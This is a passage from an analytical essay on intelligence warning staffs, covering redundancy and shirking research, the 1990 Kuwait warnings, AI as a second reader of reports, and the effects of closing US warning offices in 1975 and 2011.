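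A warning staff is unlikely to be independent if it reads the same reports as the line offices and has the same beliefs about foreign governments. Suppose the line offices miss 40 threats, 30 because no useful report arrived or because everyone shared a mistaken assumption, and ten because their analysts were busy. A staff with the same sources and assumptions could catch only those last ten. If it catches six, S is 15 percent, even though its analysts are as able as those in the line offices.

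A staff can therefore raise S by getting information the line offices lack, starting from different assumptions, or having more time. Most of Grabo's case rests on time. That is a good argument if line analysts miss threats mainly because they are busy, but a weaker one if they miss them because everyone believes the same wrong thing.

### What false alarms do to the total

A catch rate doesn't count false alarms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the intelligence agencies follow 200 tense situations a year and four become crises. The line offices warn of 60 percent of the crises, or 2.4 a year on average, and raise false alarms on 3 percent of the other 196 situations, or about six a year. About 29 percent of their warnings are then correct.

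The warning staff then reviews every case the line offices did not warn about. It catches a quarter of the missed crises, or 0.4 a year. Because its job is to consider unlikely dangers, it also raises false alarms on 10 percent of the remaining quiet cases, or about 19 a year. The share of all warnings that prove right falls to about 10 percent, and about one in 50 of the staff's own warnings is right.

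In this example the country gets one extra warning of a real crisis every two and a half years, along with nearly 50 false alarms. That may still be worthwhile if a false alarm means an afternoon of checking and a missed crisis means a war, as in Grabo's example of Pearl Harbor, but it is not worthwhile if each alarm means moving troops.

The result depends heavily on how readily the staff warns. If it raised false alarms on only 1 percent of the quiet cases and still caught a quarter of the missed crises, about 26 percent of all warnings would be correct. But a staff that warns less readily will probably also miss more crises.

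### More guards and less security

The worry that line analysts will relax has a close parallel in nuclear security. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States rushed to add guards at its nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that more guards could make the sites less secure.

Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints the passages in which Sagan explains how backups can make a system less safe. One danger is that the backup itself causes a general failure. An extra engine can keep an airliner flying, but it can also catch fire and destroy the other engines. Another is "social shirking", in which people become less reliable because they expect others to do the work. This can happen with guards but not with engines, because guards know about each other. Finally, people may take more risks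 because they trust the backup.

Sagan's example of risk-taking is the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in a booster rocket. Managers at the company that made the booster first wanted to postpone the launch, but changed their minds after an official reminded them that there was a backup seal. The cold had affected both seals. Other writers blame pressure to launch, or rules under which people had gradually come to treat the danger as normal.

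All three dangers could apply to a warning staff. The equivalent of the engine fire would be a series of false alarms that led officials to ignore every warning, including those from line offices. Critics of warning staffs usually point to shirking. The equivalent of the Challenger decision would be a manager taking analysts off a quiet country because the warning staff is watching it, even though the staff relies on those analysts for its information.

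Sagan's argument shows that extra guards could do harm, but not that they usually do. Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) examined the numbers Sagan had used to illustrate shirking. In his example, one guard alone is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so with six guards it falls to zero. Bunn thought it more plausible that each new guard would reduce the others' effectiveness by a proportion of what was left. If that proportion is 5 percent, the force quickly becomes almost 100 percent effective as guards are added.

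Even under Sagan's harsher rule, adding a second guard improves security. Each guard would be 60 percent effective, so if they acted independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is 84 percent, compared with 75 percent for one guard alone. The losses come from adding the third and later guards. Setting up a single warning staff is more like adding a second guard than a sixth, although the staff will be less independent than the guards in this calculation.

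Bunn also pointed out that people can be braver when they aren't alone. Guards at some American nuclear plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. They might stay and fight if they were part of a larger force. Similarly, a line analyst who would hesitate to contradict a whole office alone might speak up if a warning staff had noticed the same evidence. In that case the staff would raise L.

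No public data existed on the size of any of these effects, so Bunn suggested measuring them in the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already hold. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, used a computer simulation instead. In the simulation, shirking mainly made extra guards less efficient. Security declined because terrorists were more likely to infiltrate a larger force. The simulation was built on Sagan's assumptions, so it mostly shows what follows from them.

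### Bystanders

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, reported the best-known experiment on how people behave when others could also act. They put students in separate rooms to discuss personal problems over an intercom. The students then heard a recording of what seemed to be another participant having a serious seizure and begging for help. Some believed that nobody else could hear it. Others believed that one or four other students were also listening, but could not find out what those students were doing.

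Eighty-five percent of the students who thought they were alone reported the seizure before the victim's microphone cut off, about two minutes after he began speaking. The figure was 62 percent for those who believed one other person was listening and 31 percent for those who believed four others were. The students who did nothing were still concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked whether he was all right when the experimenter came in.

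However, the victim needs only one person to act. If each of n bystanders has a chance P of helping, and they act independently, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. By this formula, the victim's chance of getting help before the microphone cut off was about 85 percent with one, two or five bystanders, so the extra people almost exactly offset the drop in each person's chance of helping. But larger groups were slower to help. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone bystanders had helped, while nobody in the largest group had. A similar delay among analysts could ruin a warning about next week, though it would do little harm to one about next year.

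One variation of the experiment comes close to testing the charge against warning staffs. Some students thought the other listener was a premedical student who had worked in a hospital emergency ward. If people leave problems to specialists, these students should have been especially slow to report the seizure, but all five reported it in time. Five people are too few to prove anything, and Darley and Latané concluded only that the other listener's expertise had made no detectable difference.

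Later research confirmed the effect but found it smaller and less uniform than first reported. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, which psychologists usually consider a small to medium effect. The effect was weaker when the bystanders were not strangers. It was also weaker in dangerous emergencies, probably because people recognize them faster.

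The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, described an experiment by Fischer in which a man became violent toward a woman. When the man was small and thin, 50 percent of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6 percent of those who had company. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44 and 40 percent.

This suggests that intelligence analysts won't leave it to the warning staff to report tanks crossing a border. They are more likely to leave it to the staff to flag an odd report that may mean nothing, which is the kind of report a warning staff exists to find.

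I expect the effect to be weaker among line analysts than among the students, who were strangers who happened to overhear an emergency and had a few minutes to think. Line analysts have an assigned subject, know their colleagues, and can telephone the warning staff to ask whether it has seen a report. They also have weeks or months to think.

### People who check each other's work

Experiments on shared checking are closer to an analyst's job. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants did several tasks at once, including checking an automated system for failures. Some worked alone and others shared the checking with a partner. Partners who expected only a team score each made fewer checks and found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone. As a result, two partners together did no better than one person.

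In the invented example, a loss of that size would cut the line offices' catch rate from 60 to 45 percent, just below the break-even point of 47, and the total catch rate would be about 59 percent. But the loss disappeared when participants expected feedback on their individual performance, and pairs then did better than people working alone. An agency could apply this by reviewing what each line office missed, including the threats that the warning staff caught in time.

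The order of the work also matters. In the 2018 experiment both partners watched at the same time, but a warning staff often reads a report after a line analyst has judged it. Cymek describes an earlier study of people inspecting copper parts, in which those who knew somebody would check after them found as many flaws as people working alone. In another study, people checking chemical products relaxed when they came second and could see the results of a very reliable first checker. If intelligence offices work the same way, the warning staff is more likely to relax than the line analysts are.

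Cymek's own experiments used images that resembled mammograms and contained very few targets. When the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, neither reduced their effort. When the marks were visible, second inspectors spent less time on each image than first inspectors. Pairs found more targets than individuals in both cases. In the last part of the experiment with visible marks, pairs found about six of nine targets, compared with about three for people working alone. They also raised more false alarms, an average of 4.3 compared with 1.6.

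These results suggest that a warning staff should read incoming reports before it reads the line office's assessment of them. They also support the worry about false alarms. But the results may not fully apply to analysts, because an inspector knows what a target looks like and finishes an image in seconds, while an analyst may not know for months whether a report mattered.

*Redundant systems influences on performance* (Conte and Jacobs, 1997) reports that people also relax more when they think the other checker is good. Line analysts would therefore be more likely to leave warning to a staff they respected than to one they looked down on.

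### What analysts and managers reported

The best evidence would come from line analysts who kept quiet because they assumed the warning staff would give the warning. The 1992 task force came close to such evidence when it found that the National Intelligence Officer for Warning had become a substitute for a wider program. But that finding is about managers who failed to build warning programs in their own agencies, and it does not show that individual analysts had stopped looking for threats.

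Many witnesses told the DCI Task Force why analysts found it hard to produce a bold warning. According to the task force's summary, analysts misjudged foreign cultures by applying American standards, and their agencies rewarded consensus and discouraged "unthinkable" interpretations. The summary does not include reliance on the warning officer among the reasons. This is some evidence against the charge that a separate staff makes other analysts warn less, although the witnesses may not have been asked about it.

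Analysts might also be wrong about whether a separate staff affects their own warnings. When Darley and Latané asked, students in the larger groups said they had been aware of the other listeners but that this had not changed what they did, although the response rates showed that it had. A better test than asking analysts would be to give line analysts the same disguised file from an old crisis, tell half of them that a warning staff will also read it, and compare how many in each half raise the alarm.

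### AI as a second reader

An AI system could read every report that reaches a line office, which might make a second look practical in every office. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) studied this possibility in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. They interviewed officials, academics and people in industry, and concluded in April 2025 that no AI system could consistently predict geopolitical crises with high accuracy.

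They saw two main obstacles. Crises are rare and poorly recorded, so most conflict datasets held at most a few hundred examples, when tens of thousands would be ideal. The decision to start a war may also depend on one leader's impulse. They were more hopeful about using AI to track signs of rising risk and to work out what might follow a sudden shock. AI could also flag anomalies in countries that few analysts watch, which would help address the old objection that a small staff cannot cover the world.

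They also wrote that the technology was changing rapidly, so their conclusion about prediction may already be out of date. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests in which bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions.

Forecasting bots answer questions that somebody has already written. If an official asks whether one country will attack another before the end of the year, a good bot may be able to give a useful estimate. A warning staff also has to notice that the question is worth asking. In the summer of 1962, the hard part was connecting a dispute over Berlin with shipments to Cuba, and no list of questions about Berlin would have revealed that connection.

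An AI system could also write its own questions. It could go through each day's reports, list the harmful events each might foreshadow, estimate their chances, and reread old reports whenever a new one arrived. It could prepare Grabo's chronologies, which few analysts had time to do, in minutes. But contests on set questions do not test how well it would choose what to ask.

Even if a system can read material cheaply, people still have to investigate each alarm it raises. A system that followed 10,000 situations a year and raised false alarms on only 1 percent of them would produce about 100 false alarms. Setting up the system would also be expensive. Balakrishnan and colleagues expected individual queries to cost little, but they compared the staffing effort for an ambitious version to the creation of the National Counterterrorism Center.

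An AI reader may also share the line offices' mistakes. If it learns about a country from the agency's own published assessments, it will probably adopt their assumptions, and S will be small no matter how fast it reads. An agency could reduce this problem by giving it the raw reports without the assessments, or by running several systems built on different material.

People can also become less attentive when they work with a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), 42 students looked for defects on circuit boards, either alone or after a robot that had marked almost 95 percent of the defects correctly. Of the five defects the robot missed, students working after it found an average of 3.3, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. Both groups searched almost all of each board and said they had tried hard, so the students working with the robot may have looked without paying full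 attention.

A similar drop would lower the line offices' catch rate in the invented example from 60 to about 47 percent. A second reader that catches a quarter of what they miss would then only bring the total back to about 60 percent. The simplest precaution is for line analysts to record their own judgment of a report before they see the AI system's assessment.

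## Access, credibility and the weak position of warning staffs

These examples count a threat as caught once somebody has warned of it, but a warning does little good if the officials who receive it don't believe it. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on 2 August 1990 is a good test of whether leaders listen to a separate warning officer, because the National Intelligence Officer for Warning issued two explicit warnings, each with a probability, in the eight days before the invasion.

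The officer was Charles Allen, who had worked at the CIA for 32 years. He had to challenge the shared assumption that Iraq still needed to recover from its war with Iran. The agencies had stated this assumption in a 1989 National Intelligence Estimate, which seemed so uncontroversial that senior officials approved it by telephone. President George H. W. Bush was trying to moderate Iraq's behavior through trade and diplomacy, so an invasion would also mean his policy had failed.

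### The weeks before the invasion of Kuwait

Michael Gordon and Bernard Trainor's *The Generals' War* (1995) gives a detailed account of these weeks. Most of its dates match a chronology that Brian Shellum compiled for the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1997.

On 16 July Iraq's foreign minister accused Kuwait of pumping too much oil and refusing to cancel Iraq's debts, which he said was equivalent to military aggression. Three days later the Defense Intelligence Agency received its first reports of two Iraqi divisions moving toward the border. Walter Lang, its senior specialist on the region, told the agency's director the same day that this was "not a rehearsal". The message then went to General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But on 20 July the agency reported in its daily digest that Iraq was unlikely to use significant force.

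On 21 July John McCreary, who ran the National Warning Staff, telephoned Allen to tell him that Iraq's best troops, the Republican Guard, had reached the southern city of Basra. The Defense Intelligence Agency raised its alert to Watch Condition 3 that day but said the deployment was probably more intimidation.

Allen then learned that a British military attaché had counted about 3,000 vehicles rushing supplies toward Kuwait, some of them from civilian ministries. He reasoned that a country short of money would not disrupt its economy just to bluff. *The Generals' War* dates the attaché's drive to 23 July, while the chronology records a similar count on 22 July.

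Allen issued a "warning of war" on 25 July, putting the chance of an Iraqi attack on Kuwait at 60 percent. Richard Russell, in a 2002 journal article quoted in SourceWatch's *Charles E. Allen*, gives the same date but describes the forecast more loosely, as a better than 60 percent chance of a military operation "of some sort".

CIA analysts were also worried, and wrote in the *National Intelligence Daily for Wednesday, 25 July 1990* (1990) that Kuwait was probably wrong to think Iraq was bluffing. They expected a first attack to be limited, because they thought Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, feared that a bigger one would bring in the United States. But they noted that his army would soon be able to carry out any operation he chose. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated the same day that Iraq could occupy all of Kuwait in five days, but thought Iraq was unlikely to use force.

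On 26 July Allen took a satellite imagery analyst to see Richard Haass, the top White House adviser on the Middle East, and left feeling that he had not persuaded Haass. On 27 July the Defense Intelligence Agency's digest reported that tensions were subsiding. The same day, Lang and several of the agency's analysts told Kuwait's ambassador unequivocally that Iraq was going to invade.

Lang sent his director another warning on 30 July. Bob Woodward's *The Commanders* quotes Lang as arguing that Saddam had moved a force "disproportionate to the task at hand" if he only wanted to bluff. The same day, many of the CIA's top experts met to discuss the crisis and set aside the view of Allen's staff that a major attack was coming.

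On 31 July the National Intelligence Council completed a paper on behalf of all the agencies. The council forecast that Iraq would probably take some military action unless Kuwait made quick concessions, but that Iraq was unlikely to seize most or all of the country. Copies were still waiting for distribution the next day, and the council's vice chairman withdrew the paper after the invasion.

New satellite photographs on the morning of 1 August showed tanks and artillery close to the border and attack aircraft at bases in southern Iraq. Allen issued a "warning of attack" in which he raised his estimate of the probability to at least 70 percent and said Iraq might try to overthrow Kuwait's ruling family. He drove to the White House to tell Haass that the attack would come by the end of the day. He also had Powell's assistant called out of a briefing and phoned Richard Clarke at the State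 Department, who alerted the department's third-ranking official, Robert Kimmitt.

Kimmitt called a meeting for that afternoon. The Defense Intelligence Agency went to Watch Condition 1. According to the agency's chronology, no American agency or command had ever done that before a conflict began. Iraqi troops crossed the border within hours.

### How officials responded

Officials had several modest options in late July. Planners at Central Command, the military headquarters for the region, suggested speeding up the aircraft carrier *Independence*, which was already on its way there, and moving ships loaded with Marine equipment toward Saudi Arabia. According to Time, State Department officials urged the Pentagon on 25 July to send the carrier as a signal.

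Kimmitt and Paul Wolfowitz, a senior Pentagon official, raised these ideas at interagency meetings but did not press them, because friendly Arab governments sounded hopeful about a settlement. Powell distrusted civilians who wanted to send forces without knowing where a crisis might lead. In the end the United States sent two refueling planes to the United Arab Emirates for a small exercise, and the Saudi ambassador quietly complained even about that.

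American diplomacy was no firmer. On 24 July the State Department's spokesperson told reporters that the United States had no defense treaty with Kuwait. According to MERIP's *Washington Watch* (1991), an assistant secretary of state told Congress the same thing two days before the invasion.

Bush sent Saddam a message on 28 July that welcomed planned talks between Iraq and Kuwait and did not warn him against attacking. A Pentagon official who saw the draft thought it much too soft, but the message went out before his department could propose another. The deputy secretary of state, whose name was on the cable, had not read it.

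### What each side can claim from the case

Supporters of a separate warning staff can point out that Allen was right and that he did what an ordinary analyst would rarely do: he gave officials a number, called his paper a warning, and delivered it to the White House in person. The regular system's last joint judgment before the invasion was wrong about the invasion's size, even though the system's analysts could see the same Iraqi army. According to *When Will We Listen?* (Mitzel, 1997), a study for the US Air War College, Allen recalled thinking that the force was much larger than Iraq needed to seize an oil field.

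Supporters of the every-analyst model can reply that Lang, a regional specialist, warned six days before Allen's first memo. CIA analysts' assessment on 25 July was also similar to Allen's, and both expected some use of force. Allen, the warning officer, was therefore not alone in seeing the danger.

However, Lang's experience does not show that regular offices warn well. His agency kept publishing calmer judgments than his own, which fits Proctor's argument that able analysts may work in offices that dilute their warnings. Lang was also senior enough to write directly to his director. A junior analyst with the same opinion might have had to accept the wording of the daily digest.

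Lang's expertise did not make officials listen to him, either. According to *The Commanders*, Powell treated Lang's 30 July message as a personal assessment with no new hard information. Powell saw that Iraq still lacked the communications, ammunition and air support needed for an attack. The objection was reasonable, but waiting for those last preparations left almost no time to respond.

It is also uncertain whether an earlier American response would have stopped the invasion. If a carrier had arrived, Saddam might have called off the attack or attacked sooner. The case is therefore better evidence about whether leaders believe warnings than about how much good the warnings would have done.

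### Why foreign leaders were more persuasive

Mitzel reports that Allen could not stop Bush's advisers from relying on what Arab leaders told them. James Baker, the secretary of state, wrote in his memoirs that King Hussein of Jordan and President Hosni Mubarak of Egypt were still offering reassurance on 31 July. Both leaders knew Saddam, and Bush could talk to them directly. Kuwait's government, which had the most to lose, also seemed calm, having partly stood down its forces on 26 July.

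There was some precedent for thinking Iraq was bluffing. CIA analysts noted that Iraq had threatened Kuwait with force before, notably in 1961 and 1973, and had backed down under international and Arab pressure. But Britain had sent troops to Kuwait in 1961, and no country did so in July 1990, so the earlier cases were a poor reason to expect Iraq to stop by itself.

Mitzel thinks that Saddam's public speeches alone should have made the invasion look nearly certain by 17 July. That judgment is much easier to make afterward, when a researcher knows which speeches to collect. Allen told Mitzel that the speeches were not a defining part of his analysis, which relied mainly on satellite images of the Iraqi buildup.

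A warner has to persuade officials as well as be right. An official who cannot check the evidence has to decide how much to trust the person presenting it. *Warning about War* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) examines warning in connection with persuasion and foreign policy, and Proctor lists persuasion among his seven principles of warning.

Bayes' theorem shows how much this trust can matter. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance of an invasion, or odds of 1 to 9, and believes the warning office is six times as likely to send a warning like this before a real invasion as before a bluff. After the warning, the odds should be 6 to 9, or a 40 percent chance. If the official instead thinks the office raises alarms so freely that the same warning, based on the same evidence, is only twice as likely before a real invasion as before a bluff, the odds should be 2 to 9, or about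 an 18 percent chance.

A second warner should raise the odds further only if that person adds new evidence or reasoning. Allen and Lang worked in different agencies, but both relied heavily on the size and position of the same Iraqi force. An official who thought Saddam had assembled the force to frighten Kuwait could dismiss both warnings for that reason.

The Arab leaders' assurances deserved similar skepticism. On 25 July Saddam told the American ambassador, April Glaspie, that he had just promised Mubarak by telephone that nothing would happen before the talks with Kuwait. He added that nothing would happen afterward either if the Kuwaitis gave Iraq "some hope". Mubarak's confidence may therefore have depended partly on a conditional promise from Saddam himself. If Saddam was deceiving his neighbors, they would have sounded just as reassuring.

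Officials also had reason to prefer the reassuring account because it let them keep their policy. If they accepted Allen's warning, they would have to admit that the effort to moderate Iraq had failed and move forces into a region whose leaders were asking them to keep a low profile. But they could have taken some precautions without accepting Allen's figure. Even an 18 percent chance of an invasion arguably justified speeding up a carrier that was already on its way.

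Kuwait later became a standard example of an ignored warning. Clarke, whom Allen had telephoned on 1 August, included it in *Warnings*, his 2017 book with R. P. Eddy about experts whose predictions of disaster were ignored. Such collections have the same weakness as Grabo's cases, because they feature the warners who turned out to be right. In *Book review* (2018), Bayesian Investor complained that only small parts of the book try to explain how to recognize a valuable warning and ignore the rest. Bush's advisers had faced that problem in July.

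### How a warning staff becomes marginal

*The Generals' War* describes Allen's post as a "bureaucratic Siberia". An office can become this isolated without anyone deciding to weaken it, if small disadvantages accumulate and make its work less useful and its managers less willing to support it.

Warning officers often struggle because they have no authority over anyone else. The 1992 task force called the creation of Allen's post a "token approach" because the government had never fully committed to giving the officer operational duties and enough support. The power to direct intelligence collection is especially important because satellites and spies can cover only a limited number of targets. The task force found little coordinated collection on possible threats beyond the warning officer's personal efforts, except on traditional dangers such as North Korea.

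In the fall of 1989, before the Kuwait crisis, American intelligence first detected fixed Scud launchers in Iraq. Imagery analysts then struggled to persuade the office that controlled the satellites to look for more, because the threat to Israel was not a priority. Analysts had trouble getting the photographs they needed to prove a suspicion because they did not already have proof.

A warning officer may also see sensitive reports late or not at all. Glaspie sent her first summary of the meeting with Saddam under a marking that severely limits distribution, even among officials with the right clearances. Such limits protect diplomacy and secret sources, but they favor the offices that deal with a country every day, and a warning officer can't ask for a report without knowing it exists.

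The warning officer therefore depends on line offices for facts, and those offices often write the most important papers. The National Intelligence Officer for the Near East drafted the council's paper of 31 July and prepared the notes that Richard Kerr, the CIA's deputy director, would use at the interagency meeting on 1 August. Allen had to contact the Near East officer to argue that an attack was only hours away. He could send his own memo to the White House, but he did not control what Kerr would say at the meeting.

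With fewer facts, a warner must rely more on inference, and the false alarms that come with watching for unlikely events start to hurt the office's reputation. In February and March 1990, Allen told the White House that a Soviet crackdown in Lithuania was imminent. Soviet special forces were active in or near Lithuania, but they did not move in. Officials who remembered this a few months later had some reason to discount his warning about Kuwait. His successes may have been harder to remember, such as his correct forecast that the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan would lead to a deadly stalemate when the White House expected a quick rebel victory.

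A warning officer's reputation can also suffer for reasons unrelated to forecasting. Allen had worked out that a White House aide, Oliver North, was using money from secret arms sales to Iran to fund rebels in Nicaragua. After the scandal broke, Allen's superiors considered sending him to the Naval War College. William Webster, who became director of the CIA in 1987, formally reprimanded him for not cooperating fully with the agency's internal investigation, though Allen later had the reprimand lifted. Allen was still working under Webster in the summer of 1990, as the government's chief warning officer.

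Ambitious analysts may notice all this and look for jobs elsewhere. One senior manager told the 1992 task force that warning was "underdeveloped, under-funded, unprofessionalized and surprisingly under-defined". In a speech published in the Department of Defense's *Warning and Crisis Management*, a warning officer of the 1980s called his post "something undescribable". It is hard to promote people for such poorly defined work. The task force also found that the National Warning Staff lacked the people and position to be a major player.

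Allen's career is a counterexample. In 1998 he took charge of coordinating collection for all the intelligence agencies, and according to an account that SourceWatch quotes, he got the job because of his reputation for challenging the system. The job gave him influence over the satellites and spies that a warning officer had to plead for. But he was unusually forceful, and an agency can't count on finding someone like him whenever the post falls vacant.

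A powerful patron can make up for many of these weaknesses by insisting on access and returning calls. But the protection may end when the patron leaves. Within months of Colby's departure in 1976, his Strategic Warning Staff faced a proposal to take away its main task. In July 1992 Gates promised the warning officer enough authority, but he left office the following January.

These disadvantages reinforce each other, since an office that officials ignore attracts less talent and is less likely to get the photographs it needs to be right next time. This account combines separate episodes, though, and no study has followed one staff through every step. Some of these disadvantages would also affect a line analyst who disagreed with the established assessment. Lang, for example, had a regular job and the right expertise, but his warnings did not change the government's policy.

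### Respected work and trusted messengers

Less than two years after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the warning officer's readers praised the office's work to the 1992 task force. The invasion may have helped the office's reputation by giving officials a vivid example of what happened when they ignored its warnings.

But leaders may praise a paper without acting on it. The task force found that officials who received warnings used the intelligence agencies' work but also disdained it, and that the agencies seemed to them divided and indecisive. A warning officer who disagrees with the regional experts may be giving a leader what he or she needs while adding to that impression.

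Proctor's proposal to have trusted personal briefers deliver warnings would help with part of this problem. Bush might have taken a warning about Kuwait more seriously from somebody he saw every morning than from an official he barely knew. But the briefer would still need to know what to say, and one who relied on the *National Intelligence Daily* on 25 July would have told Bush that Iraq was probably not bluffing but would probably attack on a small scale. It might have been best for the briefer to present both this judgment and Allen's, and to explain why Allen thought the army was too large for a limited operation.

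Writers also disagree about whether warnings should have their own papers. Bobby W. feared that readers would dismiss separate papers on unlikely events. A review of the book *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* (2025) in a CIA journal reports that many of its case studies favor direct, clear warnings, often in dedicated papers, over warnings inside routine reports. The Kuwait case gives some support to each view. The CIA's doubts about a bluff were easy to miss among items on Liberia, Soviet housing and Taiwan's stock market, while the purpose of a memo called a "warning of war" was clear. But Haass received that warning and apparently was not convinced.

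Even a warning from a senior official can fail to prompt enough action. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the director of the CIA flew to Moscow to deliver a warning in person, and the United States published intelligence it would normally have kept secret. A former Defense Intelligence Agency officer argued in The Cipher Brief that governments still did too little before the attack, since they imposed the heaviest sanctions and sent much military aid only afterward.

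He blamed this partly on incentives. An official who acts on a false alarm faces visible personal consequences, while the blame for ignoring a correct warning is spread across many people. He also thought that nobody was responsible for the step between receiving a warning and deciding how to respond. He had seen the opposite at the company where he then worked, whose leaders moved employees out of danger before the invasion on his team's advice. This is his own account of his team's success, and a company can evacuate an office far more easily than a government can impose sanctions or send weapons.

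He mainly proposes making a named official responsible for turning warnings into action, and having leaders rehearse deciding how to respond to warnings before a crisis. In July 1990 such an official would have had to tell Bush either to move the carrier or to accept the risk of leaving it where it was, whether the warning came from Allen or from Lang.

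## What happened after warning staffs were closed

If leaders often ignore warning staffs, a government might lose little by closing them. The United States closed its National Indications Center in 1975 and abolished its national warning post in 2011. Canada's public health agency kept a warning unit open but let it issue almost no alerts. Nobody planned these changes as a test, but they are the closest thing to one in the dispute over dedicated warning staffs.

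### The change of 1975

By the early 1970s the Watch Committee and the center that supported it had few defenders. According to Marchio, CIA officials complained that the committee's report was bland because its members used compromise language to hide major disagreements. Colby thought the committee spent its time on small problems and neglected the big ones.

The Strategic Warning Staff that replaced the center watched only for military action by the Soviet Union and its allies, by China, or by North Korea. When senior officials reviewed the plan in December 1974, William Hyland, the State Department's representative, cautioned that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia would matter a great deal in Washington even though Yugoslavia was not an American ally. He also worried that the new staff might not warn anyone until a situation had become very serious. Colby's aides had already rejected a wider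 task because a small staff could not watch the whole world, and they left lesser crises to the National Intelligence Officers and their Alert Memoranda.

The memoranda worked well at first. The agencies issued 15 in the first year, and General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, read all of them. His aides said he seldom learned anything new or startling from them, but that they did focus his attention on a particular trouble spot.

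From August 1976 until late 1978, the agencies issued none. Marchio blames the departure of the officials who had pushed for the change, a quick succession of directors, and the distraction of congressional investigations. During this gap, unrest broke out in Iran that forced the shah to flee in early 1979. In November 1978 The New York Times reported that President Jimmy Carter had sent his top aides a memo criticizing the intelligence agencies' work on predicting crises, mainly because the CIA had not warned of the turmoil in Iran.

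Hyland had a point about the staff's narrow task, which did not include Iran. But the case is also evidence against leaving warning to people with other work. The National Intelligence Officers were responsible for warning of crises like this one, and they had stopped using the paper that Colby created for that purpose.

In August 1978 a House committee recommended appointing a senior official to lead warning, and the post of National Intelligence Officer for Warning soon followed. Marchio cites the intelligence scholar Philip H. J. Davies, who credits the agencies with accurate warnings about the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the political crisis in Poland and the start of the Iran-Iraq war.

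### The closure of 2011

In 2011 nobody took over all of the warning officer's duties. The National Intelligence Managers whom Kojm described were each responsible for a whole region or subject, so warning was only a small part of their work. The Pentagon kept its own warning network.

Officials also began to talk about "anticipatory intelligence" more than strategic warning. Treverton, the former National Intelligence Council chairman, wrote that warning alerts particular officials to events that are fairly specific and relatively close, while anticipatory intelligence is more about trends. An analyst could publish an excellent paper on political decay in an allied country without telling any official to prepare for a coup.

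The best-known criticisms of the closure, by Gentry and Gordon and by Treverton, date from 2019. By then the critics knew about later surprises such as Russia's seizure of Crimea, so their arguments explain those surprises more than they predict them. But their reasoning implies that agencies without a warning officer should miss more threats, especially in places that few line analysts watch.

### Ten cases

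The table lists some well-known cases from before and after the 2011 change.

| Event | National warning office | Who warned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, 1968 | Watch Committee and National Indications Center | The warning system reported that Soviet forces were ready to intervene | Some officials were still surprised |
| Arab-Israeli war, 1973 | Watch Committee and National Indications Center | Nobody gave a clear warning | Surprise |
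| Iranian revolution, 1978–79 | Strategic Warning Staff, whose task excluded Iran | The agencies issued no Alert Memoranda for most of the crisis | Surprise |
| Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, 1979 | Warning officer and Strategic Warning Staff | The agencies, in Alert Memoranda | Accurate warning |
| Iraqi invasion of Kuwait, 1990 | Warning officer and National Warning Staff | The warning officer and a regional specialist | Accurate warnings, little action |
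| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Warning officer and National Warning Staff | The agencies warned of an attack but not of its time or place | Too little protection |
| Russian seizure of Crimea, 2014 | None | American agencies publicly called Crimea a possible flashpoint | Surprise |
| Russian interference in the US election, 2016 | None | Dutch and American agencies | Early detection, slow delivery |
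| Fall of Kabul, 2021 | None | Accounts differ | Surprise at the speed of the collapse |
| Russian invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | None | American agencies | Accurate warning of the invasion; Ukraine's resistance underestimated |

Both periods include failures, an accurate warning, and at least one threat that somebody saw in time, though this had little effect. The table therefore offers little evidence for the prediction that the agencies would do worse after 2011, and no evidence that they did better.

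Some of the entries are also debatable. The former Defense Intelligence Agency officer who wrote in The Cipher Brief lists the fall of Kabul among the cases where institutions failed to act on valid warnings. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, describes it as a surprise to the United States. Both could be right if analysts expected the Afghan government to fall but not so quickly.

### Success by degree

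Ikani thinks that sorting warnings into successes and failures hides where they go wrong. She proposes judging each case on three dimensions:

- **Analytical:** whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time.
- **Process:** whether the warning reached people who could act on it.
- **Political:** whether those people took it seriously and considered what to do.

Each dimension gets one of five grades: full success, near success, moderate success/failure, significant failure or complete failure. A full success requires only that leaders receive the warning in time, understand it and consider their options, even if they don't stop the threat.

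Ikani's study of Crimea is about the European Union, which has no spies of its own and depends on the intelligence its members share. In October 2013 its delegation in Moscow warned that Russia might use Crimea to retaliate if Ukraine signed an agreement with the EU. Early in 2014 its consulate in Crimea reported troop movements. The foreign ministers of Poland and Sweden also warned their colleagues in person, but many dismissed them as "Russia hawks". She grades the analysis as a moderate success/failure, the process as a near success and the political response as a significant failure.

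This pattern resembles Kuwait in 1990, when accurate warnings reached officials who did not believe them. A better warning staff might have improved the analysis, but the main problem was that governments with strong economic ties to Russia did not want to hear it. Annexation also seemed far-fetched to outsiders. In a worldwide poll of 905 international relations scholars shortly before Russia acted, only 14 percent thought it likely.

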